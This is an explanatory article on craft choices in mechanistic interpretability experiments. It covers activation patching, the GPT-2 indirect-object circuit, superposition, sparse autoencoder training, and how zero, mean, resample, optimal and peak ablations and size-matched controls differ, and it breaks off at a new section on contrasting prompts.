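# Craft choices in activation patching and sparse autoencoder experiments

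## How activation patching and sparse autoencoders work

Activation patching and sparse autoencoders are methods in mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to work out which computations inside a trained neural network produce its outputs. Both methods work on activations, the vectors of numbers that parts of a network produce while it processes an input. In activation patching, the experimenter replaces an activation in one run of the network with one saved from a run on another input, and measures how the output changes. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network. The experimenter trains it to reconstruct each activation using only a few of its many units, in the hope that each unit will represent something a person can recognise. Roughly, patching shows where in a network a piece of information matters, and an autoencoder suggests what that information might be.

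Researchers worked out much of the craft for both methods on GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019 that is tiny by today's standards.

### Inside a transformer

GPT-2 small, like most later language models, is a transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. In GPT-2 small, each embedding has 768 entries. The vectors then pass through 12 layers, each containing 12 attention heads (144 in total) and a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

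These components do not overwrite a token's vector. They add to it. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives a simplified form of the update, which comes to this:

$$r^{(\ell+1)}_t = r^{(\ell)}_t + a^{(\ell)}_t + m^{(\ell)}_t$$

Here $r^{(\ell)}_t$ is the vector for the token at position $t$ as it enters layer $\ell$, $a$ is what the attention heads add to it and $m$ is what the MLP adds. Researchers call the running sum $r$ the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that the stream at any layer is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the earlier layers. Each component's contribution is a separate term in the sum, so an experimenter can swap one term without changing the others at that layer.

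An MLP works on one token position at a time, while attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the tokens before it, takes a weighted average of vectors derived from their residual streams, and adds a transformed version of the result to the current token's stream. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. Researchers usually name a head by its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

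After the last layer the model multiplies the final token's vector by a matrix, which gives one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. The denominator is the same for every token, so the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. If "Paris" has a logit 3 higher than "Rome", the model gives "Paris" about 20 times the probability, whatever the other tokens' scores are.

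### Activation patching in three runs

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the basic procedure with two prompts. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model should complete with "Paris". The corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", with the answer "Rome".

1. In the clean run, the experimenter gives the model the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves the activations.
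2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter gives it the Colosseum prompt and records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model again processes the Colosseum prompt, but the experimenter replaces the activation of one component with the one saved from the clean run. Everything after that component then runs as normal.

If the model now answers "Paris", the patched component carried information about which landmark the prompt named, and that information was enough to change the answer. Usually the answer moves only part of the way, so the experimenter needs a number. One common choice is the logit difference (LD), here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", rescaled by the gap between the two unpatched runs:

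$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The effect is then 6/8, or 0.75. An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Zhao treats effects outside this range as a sign that the patched site interacts nonlinearly with the rest of the computation, rather than as mistakes.

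The experimenter repeats the third run for every component of interest and plots the scores. A component can be as coarse as the whole residual stream at one token or as fine as a single number inside an MLP. Every patch requires another run of the model, so fine-grained sweeps of large models take a lot of compute. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes a shortcut that estimates all the patches at once from two forward passes and one backward pass, by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient of the score. For patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, Nanda estimates that the shortcut takes about 30,000 times less compute. The estimates are decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, but bad for the whole residual stream.

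A patch can only pick up what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts above are English sentences about a landmark's location, so a component that represents the language, or the fact that the answer is a place, has nearly the same activation in both runs and scores close to zero. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use this to isolate particular properties through the choice of prompts. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and its Italian translation would locate where the model stores the language, and patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" would locate what selects the attribute to recall.

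### The indirect object identification task

A large part of the evidence about patching comes from one small task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 small on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next token is "Mary", the indirect object of the second clause, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. The subject, "John", occurs twice, and the two occurrences are usually labeled S1 and S2. A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

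GPT-2 small does this well. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the logit of the indirect object was on average 3.56 higher than the logit of the subject, and it was higher 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model. The gap presumably comes from the scoring, since ranking "Mary" above "John" is easier than ranking it above every other token in the vocabulary.

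Wang and colleagues then looked for the circuit, the subset of components and connections that carries out the task. They started at the logits and worked backwards using path patching. In path patching, the replaced activation reaches only the later components that the experimenter has chosen, whereas an ordinary patch affects everything downstream of the component. The circuit they found has 26 attention heads in seven classes.

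Information flows through the circuit roughly as follows. Duplicate token heads at S2 (the second "John") attend back to S1 (the first) and add a signal to the residual stream that this token has occurred before, and where. Induction heads and previous token heads together produce much the same signal by another route. At the last token of the prompt, four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) attend to S2 and copy the signal to that last token, where it makes the three name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend less to "John". Name movers attend to a name and copy it to the output. With "John" suppressed, they put an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary".

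Wang and colleagues checked the copying separately. They passed the vector for a name directly through each name mover's weights and looked at which tokens scored highest. The name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, are negative name movers. They also attend to names but lower the logit of the name they attend to, which makes the right answer less likely. It is unclear why training produces such heads. Wang and colleagues speculate that the heads keep the model from being very confident when it is wrong, which the training loss penalizes heavily.

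Wang and colleagues did not expect the last class. When they disabled all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They labelled eight of these heads "backup name movers".

Two results support this account. The circuit alone, with average activations in place of everything outside it, reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. The account also yielded a successful prediction: if the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should confuse it. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt made the model prefer the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of John instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found this trick without knowing the circuit. The larger gap is that they left the MLPs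 in place throughout. Disabling all the MLPs after the first layer made the model unable to do the task, so the circuit describes what the heads do given working MLPs.

In a worked example on the same task, Nanda patched the residual stream at each layer and position in turn. The two prompts had the same opening clause, but the clean one ended "John gave the bag to" and the corrupted one ended "Mary gave the bag to". Patching restored the clean answer only at the second subject in the early layers and only at the final token in the late layers. The switch happened around layers 7 and 8, where the S-inhibition heads are.

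That agreement is good evidence about where the information travels, but it doesn't show what the model computes from it. Nanda notes that the results would have been the same if heads in layers 7 and 8 had instead moved the name "John" itself to the end and the model had worked out the duplication there.

### Superposition

Heads are a convenient unit for patching, but a single head's output is a vector that mixes many things together. The natural finer unit is the neuron, one entry in the vector inside an MLP. Neurons are hard to interpret, though. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic.

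The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a concept or property of the input, and the hypothesis assigns each one a direction in activation space. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. The space can therefore fit many more than $n$ features if some overlap between them is tolerable.

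The cost of overlap is interference. Suppose the activation is $h = \sum_j x_j w_j$, where $x_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ and $w_j$ is its direction, a vector of length one. Projecting $h$ onto the direction of feature $i$ gives

$$w_i \cdot h = x_i + \sum_{j\neq i} x_j\,(w_i \cdot w_j)$$

Here $x_i$ is the value we want, and the sum is cross-talk from the other features. If nearly all the $x_j$ are zero on any given input, there is little cross-talk. So superposition is worthwhile when features are sparse, meaning rarely active.

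*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest example, which stores two on-off features in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. $h$ is positive when only the first feature is on and negative when only the second is. The code fails only when both are on, because they cancel to zero. If each feature is independently on 1% of the time, this happens in about one of every 10,000 inputs, and a decoder that handles positive and negative values separately recovers about 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear decoder recovers half the variance, however rare the features are.

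Networks can learn such codes in training without anyone designing them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

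These are toy networks whose features the researchers chose in advance. That language models do the same is an inference, and polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for it than they may seem. Shi and colleagues show that if two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons, every neuron responds to both features even though the features don't overlap.

### The sparse autoencoder

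If an activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, one can try to recover the list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this in two steps. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer vector $z$, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take the standard form as their baseline. In lighter notation it is

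$$z = \text{ReLU}(W(x - c) + b)$$

$$\hat{x} = Dz + c$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. $W$ and $D$ are matrices, $b$ and $c$ are offset vectors, and training determines all four. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, which "fires" on a token when its value is above zero. Each latent's column in $D$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The word "latent" is deliberately neutral because experiments have to test whether a latent matches a feature that the model uses.

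The number of latents is called the dictionary size, or width. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from an MLP layer with 512 neurons. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues developed the approach independently at about the same time in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024). Gao and colleagues later trained autoencoders with up to 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

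With more latents than dimensions, copying the input is easy and teaches nobody anything. The training loss therefore has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' values times a constant $\lambda$, and it pushes most of them to zero. The penalty only works if the decoder columns have a fixed length. Otherwise training could halve every latent and double every column, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

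Two numbers describe the result. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. An autoencoder that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one 1. Gao and colleagues report the fraction on the right by itself, as normalised error, so an error of 0.1 in their terms is an explained variance of 90%. The two numbers pull against each other: letting more latents fire usually improves the reconstruction.

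Ideally, the penalty would be on L0, but L0 is a count that changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. L1 is used instead, but it makes latents too small even when they should be active. For example, if a single latent's correct value is $a$, minimising $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$ gives $z = a - \lambda/2$. This shrinkage is one reason researchers have looked for other ways to control sparsity.

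- ReLU with L1 controls sparsity indirectly, through $\lambda$, and the experimenter finds out the L0 after training.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so L0 equals $k$ by construction and the loss needs no penalty.
- BatchTopK makes the same selection over a whole batch of tokens, which fixes the average at $k$ but lets some tokens use more latents than others.
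- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and zeroes it below that value. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train it with a penalty on L0 directly, using an approximate gradient in place of the missing one.

All four are based on the assumption that a feature is one direction with one strength, which may not be true of some features. Shi and colleagues cite work that found days of the week and months laid out in circles within two-dimensional planes, though it is disputed whether the circle is itself the feature. Zhao adds that if two features always occur together in the training data, an autoencoder cannot separate them, whatever loss is used.

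### The choices each method leaves open

Someone who sets out to patch activations has to decide:

- which components to replace, at which token positions, and whether singly or many at once;
- what to put in place of the original activation, such as zeros, an average, or the activation from another input;
- how the corrupted prompt should differ from the clean one;
- whether to patch clean activations into the corrupted run (denoising), as in the procedure above, or corrupted ones into the clean run (noising);
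- which number to measure the effect by, for instance the logit difference or the probability of the right token;
- if the aim is a circuit, how to test that the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour.

For a sparse autoencoder the decisions are:

- which layer to take activations from, and whether from the residual stream or from one component's output;
- what text to collect them on, and how much of it;
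- how many latents to train;
- how many of them should fire at once, and which of the four versions should enforce it;
- what to do about latents that never fire and latents that fire on a large share of tokens;
- which scores to accept as evidence that the autoencoder is any good.

The two lists can also meet in one experiment, since a latent is itself something that a researcher can patch or ablate.

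## What to put in place of a removed activation

To remove a head from a transformer, an experimenter has to replace the head's output with another vector, because the model has no setting that marks a component as missing and later layers read whatever the residual stream contains. Researchers call this ablation, and its main versions differ only in the replacement vector.

Let $A(x)$ be a component's output on prompt $x$. Let $M_A(x, a)$ be the model's output on $x$ when the experimenter replaces $A(x)$ with $a$ and lets everything after the component run as normal. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the set of prompts under study.

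- Zero ablation computes $M_A(x, 0)$.
- Mean ablation computes $M_A(x, \mu)$, where $\mu = \mathbb{E}_{X' \sim \mathcal{D}}[A(X')]$ is the component's average output.
- Resample ablation computes $M_A(x, A(x'))$, where $x'$ is another prompt from $\mathcal{D}$.
- Optimal ablation computes $M_A(x, a^*)$, where $a^*$ is the constant that changes the model's predictions least:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D}}\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)$$

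Here $M(X)$ is the intact model's output and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated predictions are from it.

The output can be written as the sum of a constant part and a part that varies with the prompt, $A(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation removes $\delta(x)$ and keeps $\mu$. Resampling also keeps $\mu$, but it swaps $\delta(x)$ for $\delta(x')$, which replaces information about the current prompt with information about a different one. Optimal ablation removes $\delta(x)$ and replaces $\mu$ with the least harmful constant.

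The dataset determines what counts as constant. If every prompt in $\mathcal{D}$ ends just before a name, then the information that a name comes next is part of $\mu$, and mean ablation preserves it. If $\mu$ were instead averaged over ordinary web text, most of that information would be in $\delta$, and mean ablation would remove it.

### A worked example

Suppose a head always adds 3 to the logit of every name. It also changes the Mary-minus-John logit difference by +2 when Mary is the right answer and by −2 when John is. On a Mary prompt, it might add 4 to Mary and 2 to John in total. Suppose the rest of the model gives Mary a logit of 11, John 10 and the word "the" 12.

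| What the head writes | Mary | John | "the" | Mary minus John | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own output | 15 | 12 | 12 | 3 | Mary |
| Zero | 11 | 10 | 12 | 1 | the |
| Mean | 14 | 13 | 12 | 1 | Mary |
| Output from a John prompt | 13 | 14 | 12 | −1 | John |

Zero and mean ablation both leave a logit difference of 1, but zero ablation also removes the boost to names in general, and the model no longer outputs a name at all. An experimenter who looks only at the logit difference will miss this. Resampling from the opposite prompt lowers the logit difference by 4, though the head contributed only 2, because it removes the evidence for Mary and adds equal evidence for John.

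If the experimenter instead resamples at random from an even mix of prompts, half the draws leave the difference at 3 and half put it at −1. The average is 1, the same as when using the mean activation. The two results match only because the head's output here goes straight to the logits. When later layers process it nonlinearly, the average result over many resamples can be quite different from the result of substituting the mean activation.

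Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. They pair each prompt $x$ with a partner $x'$ that has the opposite answer. If $m$ is the midpoint of the component's two values, then writing the value $v$ is a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a(x') - a(x)}$$

A dose of +1 gives the original value, 0 gives the midpoint and −1 gives the partner's value. In the example above, the logit difference at dose $\lambda$ is $1 + 2\lambda$.

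Setting an activation to zero can produce any dose on this scale. For example, suppose a neuron has the value 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones, so the midpoint is 4. Setting it to 0 on a true statement is a dose of −4, which puts it four times as far from the midpoint, on the "false" side, as a false statement would. On a false statement, setting it to 0 is a dose of +4, so the ablation amplifies the signal it was supposed to remove.

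Ahmad and colleagues tested the scale on four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the effect. As they changed the dose on those neurons between +1 and −1, the contributions of later units changed roughly linearly. Of 81 such units, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those opposed the main neurons less as the signal weakened. Seven of the ten heads they could reach in the IOI circuit behaved this way too. This offers a simpler explanation of backup heads, in which some of the apparent compensation is existing opposition that stops when the signal does. The amount of apparent compensation an experimenter sees would then depend on the dose. The linear relationship breaks down beyond −1, where zero ablation of the invented neuron would fall.

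### The argument against zero ablation

Heimersheim and Nanda call mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, and prefer activations from corrupted prompts to both. The usual argument behind such advice goes:

1. Zero is an arbitrary value for an activation.
2. Writing it pushes later layers off distribution, into states unlike those of normal use.
3. What a model does in such states is a poor guide to what it normally does.

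Zero is a more arbitrary replacement in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) tested seven model families on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, ablating the 1% of units most involved in each grammatical phenomenon. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral, the drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 or higher. This was almost guaranteed, because the mean activations in those models were around 0.0001 or smaller, so both methods set the units to nearly the same value. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose means are often well away from zero. Much of the advice about patching comes from work on GPT-2.

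The result is similar for whole heads in a newer model. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means, a smaller difference than the spread across random subsets of the data. So zero is often a harmless substitute for the mean, and checking takes one pass over the data to compute the means.

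Replacing an activation with zero pushes the model off distribution, but so does nearly every other replacement. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that the parts of a network are almost deterministically related, in that the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value. Changing one neuron and leaving the rest alone therefore gives a combination that would practically never occur otherwise.

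Patching can produce an unnatural activation even when the new value is a natural one. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a short proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a layer has two numbers and its natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Take the first coordinate from the point $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$. Both points are natural, but the patched point $(r, r)$ is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the origin, outside the disc. The same thing can happen with any shape except a box lined up with the axes. They also measured three common interventions in real networks, including replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. All three moved activations further from the natural distribution than ordinary variation does.

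It is also worth working out how far each replacement moves the activation. If $\sigma^2$ is the average squared distance of $A(x)$ from its mean, the average squared size of the change is

$$\text{mean: } \sigma^2 \qquad \text{resample: } 2\sigma^2 \qquad \text{zero: } \sigma^2 + \|\mu\|^2$$

A random resample moves the activation about 1.4 times as far as the mean does, because it combines the deviations of two prompts. Zeroing moves it furthest only when $\|\mu\|^2$ exceeds $\sigma^2$. However, the mean may be a value that never occurs. For example, the invented head always favours one name by 2, but its average output favours neither. Resampling always inserts a value that the component really produces, but it changes the activation more than the mean does, and the new value may conflict with the rest of the prompt.

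Whether an unnatural state misleads depends on what the experimenter wants to claim. Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless divergence from "pernicious" divergence. Divergence is harmless if, for example, the next layer multiplies by a matrix $W$ and the unnatural part $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$. Then $W(h + v) = Wh$, so the change has no effect downstream. In the pernicious case, the unnatural activation switches on a pathway the model does not normally use, and the output may even match what the experimenter predicted. Their examples of pernicious divergence are synthetic, so they show that it can happen, but not how often it does in language models.

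*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for models that score text, measures how far a patched activation is from normal ones, allowing for how much each direction usually varies. It labels a distant patch harmless if its effect is small and pernicious if its effect is large. Patching an important component should also have a large effect, so the pernicious label is a reason to look closer but doesn't prove that the abnormal activation caused the effect.

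A replacement activation can do damage even if it is on distribution. Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage: deletion, which removes information the model needed, and spoofing, which adds false information, either by making the model treat the prompt as a different one or by contradicting the rest of the network. Suppose a classifier relies entirely on one component to distinguish two equally likely inputs. If that information is deleted, the best prediction is 50:50, for a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. If the experimenter instead substitutes the other input's activation, which is on distribution, the classifier gives the wrong answer with certainty and the loss is infinite.

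Zero ablation can be milder than mean or resample ablation. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compared the three on a circuit in two ways. Removing the circuit gave it scores of 81% under zero ablation, 74% under mean ablation and 75% under resample ablation. Keeping only the circuit and replacing everything else preserved the prediction in 33%, 5% and 3% of cases, respectively. This is probably because zeroed components add nothing to the stream, while resampled ones add content from another prompt that the circuit has to compete with.

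So the argument doesn't justify a general ban. It is strongest where activations have a large mean, and there it is a reason to avoid reading the damage from zeros as a measure of lost information. Several questions do call for zeros:

- The constant part may be what the experimenter is asking about. In the worked example, only zero ablation reveals that the head makes names likely in general.
- The question may be whether a model can do without a head altogether. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses zeros for this reason in a study of heads that emerge when developers train models to reason, and takes a large drop only as evidence that the head is necessary under complete removal. The mean ablations it tried often barely distinguished one group of heads from another, though that alone doesn't show which method was right.
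- The model may have learned what zero means. Dropout is a training method that randomly sets activations to zero, so a model trained that way has met missing components before. Li and Janson accept zero ablation as an accurate measure of deletion there, but warn that dropout also encourages a network to spread the same work over many components, which makes it harder to interpret.

An engineer who prunes a model, deleting components to reduce its compute, can still replace a removed activation with its mean instead of zero. The mean is a constant, so it can go into a bias term with almost no extra compute.

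### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson ask how well the model could have done on the task without the component. They require that the replacement carry no information about the current prompt. Zeros, means and independently drawn resamples all qualify. They argue that the right choice is the qualifying replacement that hurts performance least, because any damage beyond that minimum cannot come from the missing information.

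The proof that optimal ablation gives the smallest effect is short. Write the expected loss from a constant $a$ as

$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_{X}\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)$$

By definition, $g(a^*) \le g(a)$ for every $a$, including zero and the mean. For resampling, let $R$ be the activation from a prompt drawn independently of $X$, so the expected loss is $\mathbb{E}_R[g(R)]$. Every value of $g(R)$ is at least $g(a^*)$, so the average is too.

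The bound holds only if the replacement is independent of the input. Researchers often resample from a partner prompt that differs only in the names, which Li and Janson call counterfactual ablation. The bound does not cover this method because the replacement still carries the sentence's structure. The bound also applies only to the loss used to define $a^*$, so the logit difference could move either way. Nobody can compute $a^*$ exactly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent. If the model's output depends linearly on the component and the loss is squared error, the mean is already optimal.

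They compared the methods on IOI, ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLPs in turn. Their loss was the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For the median component, the optimal-ablation effect was 11.1% of the zero-ablation effect, 17.7% of the resampling effect and 33.0% of the mean-ablation effect. Most of the effect measured by the older methods was therefore what they call spoofing.

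Counterfactual ablation is a useful comparison because its carefully chosen prompts are meant to limit the same problem. The ranking of components under optimal ablation had a correlation of 0.907 with the counterfactual ranking, compared with about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. The effect sizes agreed less well. For the median component, the effect under optimal ablation was 88.9% of the counterfactual effect, but the average across all components was 0.0035 under optimal ablation and 0.0296 under counterfactual ablation. The two methods must therefore differ greatly on some components with large effects.

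Li and Janson next looked for circuits of edges, the connections from one component's output to another's input. GPT-2 small has 32,491 such edges. When they kept 1,000 edges for IOI and replaced the rest with optimal constants, the loss was 32% lower than the best they found with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampling. They read this as evidence that small circuits explain more of the behaviour than earlier tests suggested.

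They also compared these results with circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had 29% lower loss than the manual one for IOI, and 42% lower for a year-completion task. Under the other methods, circuits with fewer edges beat the manual ones by 70% to 85%. This favours optimal ablation if the manual circuits are trustworthy. But the constants are trained to make the remaining circuit work, which probably lowers the loss of mediocre circuits as well as good ones.

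Li and Janson concede that the constants might bring out mechanisms the model doesn't normally use for the task. They think this unlikely on complex tasks because so much redundancy would waste capacity. The backup name movers in IOI weaken this argument because they are exactly that kind of redundancy. A second limit, which optimal ablation shares with mean ablation, is that the constant can preserve any information common to all the prompts. A head that only made names more likely would score about zero on IOI, even if the model failed without it.

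Li and Janson studied factual recall in GPT-2 XL, using prompts like "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". An earlier method hid the subject by adding Gaussian noise to its embeddings. They replaced those embeddings with a trained constant, then restored one part of the network at a time to see how much of the right answer's lost probability came back. Hiding the subject cut the average probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 12.3% with noise and to 8.7% with the constant.

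The constant localized recall more sharply than noise did. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, whereas no five-layer window recovered more than 20.2% with noise. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Li and Janson measured this on prompts they had not used to train the constant, so overfitting to particular facts does not explain the difference. The sharper localization could still be wrong, and they leave open whether it would help with editing facts.

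### Centring on the peak

Instead of training a constant for every component, one can replace a neuron's activation with the value it takes most often, as Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) propose in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. They sort the neuron's activations into narrow bins, find the fullest bin and use its midpoint as the replacement. They reason that a neuron has a default value when nothing relevant is in the input, and that moving it away from this default adds noise. For most of the attention neurons they looked at, the distribution of activations had a single peak near zero, but some distributions peaked elsewhere or had two peaks.

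They ablated randomly chosen neurons in four models and measured how often the model's top prediction was correct. These are the results with half of the attention neurons ablated, averaged over three random selections:

| Model | Intact | Peak | Mean | Zero | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 55.1% | 44.5% | 42.4% | 41.8% | 26.0–29.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1% | 51.3% | 49.7% | 48.0% | 17.9–27.0% |
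| RoBERTa Large | 73.0% | 52.6% | 51.1% | 48.7% | 16.1–24.8% |
| ViT Base (images) | 80.3% | 47.7% | 48.7% | 48.7% | 39.3% |

Peak ablation did the least damage in the three language models, but its lead over mean ablation was clearly larger than the variation between selections only in Mistral. With 90% of the neurons ablated, the order reversed in RoBERTa, with 11.2% for zero ablation, 10.5% for mean ablation and 6.4% for peak ablation. The resampling figures are poor evidence of how well the method works as circuit researchers use it, because the replacement activations came from random characters, random tokens, generated text or random pixels rather than from similar prompts.

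Less damage also may not mean a better ablation here. Suppose the invented head favours Mary on 60% of prompts. Its peak is then +2, so peak ablation leaves its contribution unchanged on those prompts, and anyone who tested only them would conclude that the head does nothing. This problem hardly arises for neurons with a single peak near zero, but for them the peak, the mean and zero are nearly the same number.

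### Size-matched nulls

The methods so far are all attempts to find a better replacement. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, keep mean ablation and add a control. The control addresses the possibility that some places in a network are fragile, so that any change as large as the ablation would do as much harm.

Mean ablation adds the vector $\Delta = \mu - A(x)$ to the residual stream. Kousar and Zia's control adds the same numbers in a shuffled order. The change has the same length and enters at the same place, but it no longer corresponds to what the component computed. They call the difference in accuracy the content effect:

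$$C = \text{accuracy}_{\text{shuffled}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{ablated}}$$

A positive $C$ means that losing the component's actual content hurts more than an arbitrary change of equal size.

One experiment compared ablation with shuffling on MambaVision, an image classifier that combines attention and Mamba layers, using 50,000 images and ten shuffles per block. In the smallest version, ablating one block reduced accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. The average content effect was −0.016 points, and only one of the 12 blocks had an effect that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Ablating the block that an ordinary ablation study would rank as most important reduced accuracy by 1.13 points, and shuffling it reduced accuracy by 1.29 points. The block's rank is therefore evidence that the network is sensitive at that point, but it doesn't show what the block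 computes.

The test did find significant content effects in two image models without Mamba layers, in seven of DeiT-Small's 12 layers and eight of Swin-T's 12 blocks. MambaVision's effects are small partly because removing any one of its blocks does so little damage. As a share of that damage, the typical content effect was 0.20 in the smallest MambaVision, 0.24 in Swin-T and 0.91 in DeiT-Small. Removing all six of MambaVision's attention blocks together caused a 20.6-point drop, compared with 7.8 points for shuffled changes that kept the alignment between blocks. The blocks therefore carry content that ablating them one at a time mostly misses.

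Shuffling can produce unnatural activations because it can move large values into positions that normally hold small ones. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the shuffled change caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation. Kousar and Zia therefore ran a second control that keeps each number in place and flips some of the signs. In MambaVision, it gave nearly the same average as shuffling. Resampling from other images ranked the blocks almost exactly as mean ablation did, and did more damage in seven of the 12, as expected from a larger change. Neither shuffling nor sign-flipping matches the direction of the real ablation's change, so a component that happens to write in a sensitive direction will still appear to have important content.

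These numbers come from image classifiers and may not carry over to language models, but similar controls in language models show why the comparison is worth making. In the grammar study, mean ablation of the selected units lowered performance by 7.88% on average, and ablating random units lowered it by 5.82%, so most of the damage had little to do with which units the researchers chose. The choice mattered much more for the maths heads in Llama-3.1-8B, where removing the chosen five lowered GSM8K performance by about 40%, compared with 6.0% for five random heads. Both controls match the number of components removed but not the size of the change.

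*DV-Lens* (2026), which intervenes on columns of a language model's weight matrices, uses random columns of similar length as a control. Its interventions succeeded 30.8% of the time, against 3.1% for the random columns. For sparse autoencoders, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) adds random latents to a control set until ablating the set would remove a vector about as long as the one removed by ablating the latents under test.

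The *DV-Lens* comparison uses one random draw per intervention, so its estimate for any single component may be unreliable. In Swin-T's first block, Kousar and Zia measured a content effect of 1.65 points with one shuffle and 0.32 with ten.

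## Which prompts to contrast and in which direction to patch

When the replacement activation comes from another prompt, a patch tests only the effect of what differs between the two prompts. The corrupted prompt should therefore change the property under study and as little else as possible. This is difficult because even a short sentence has several properties that tend to change together.

### What each corrupted prompt traces

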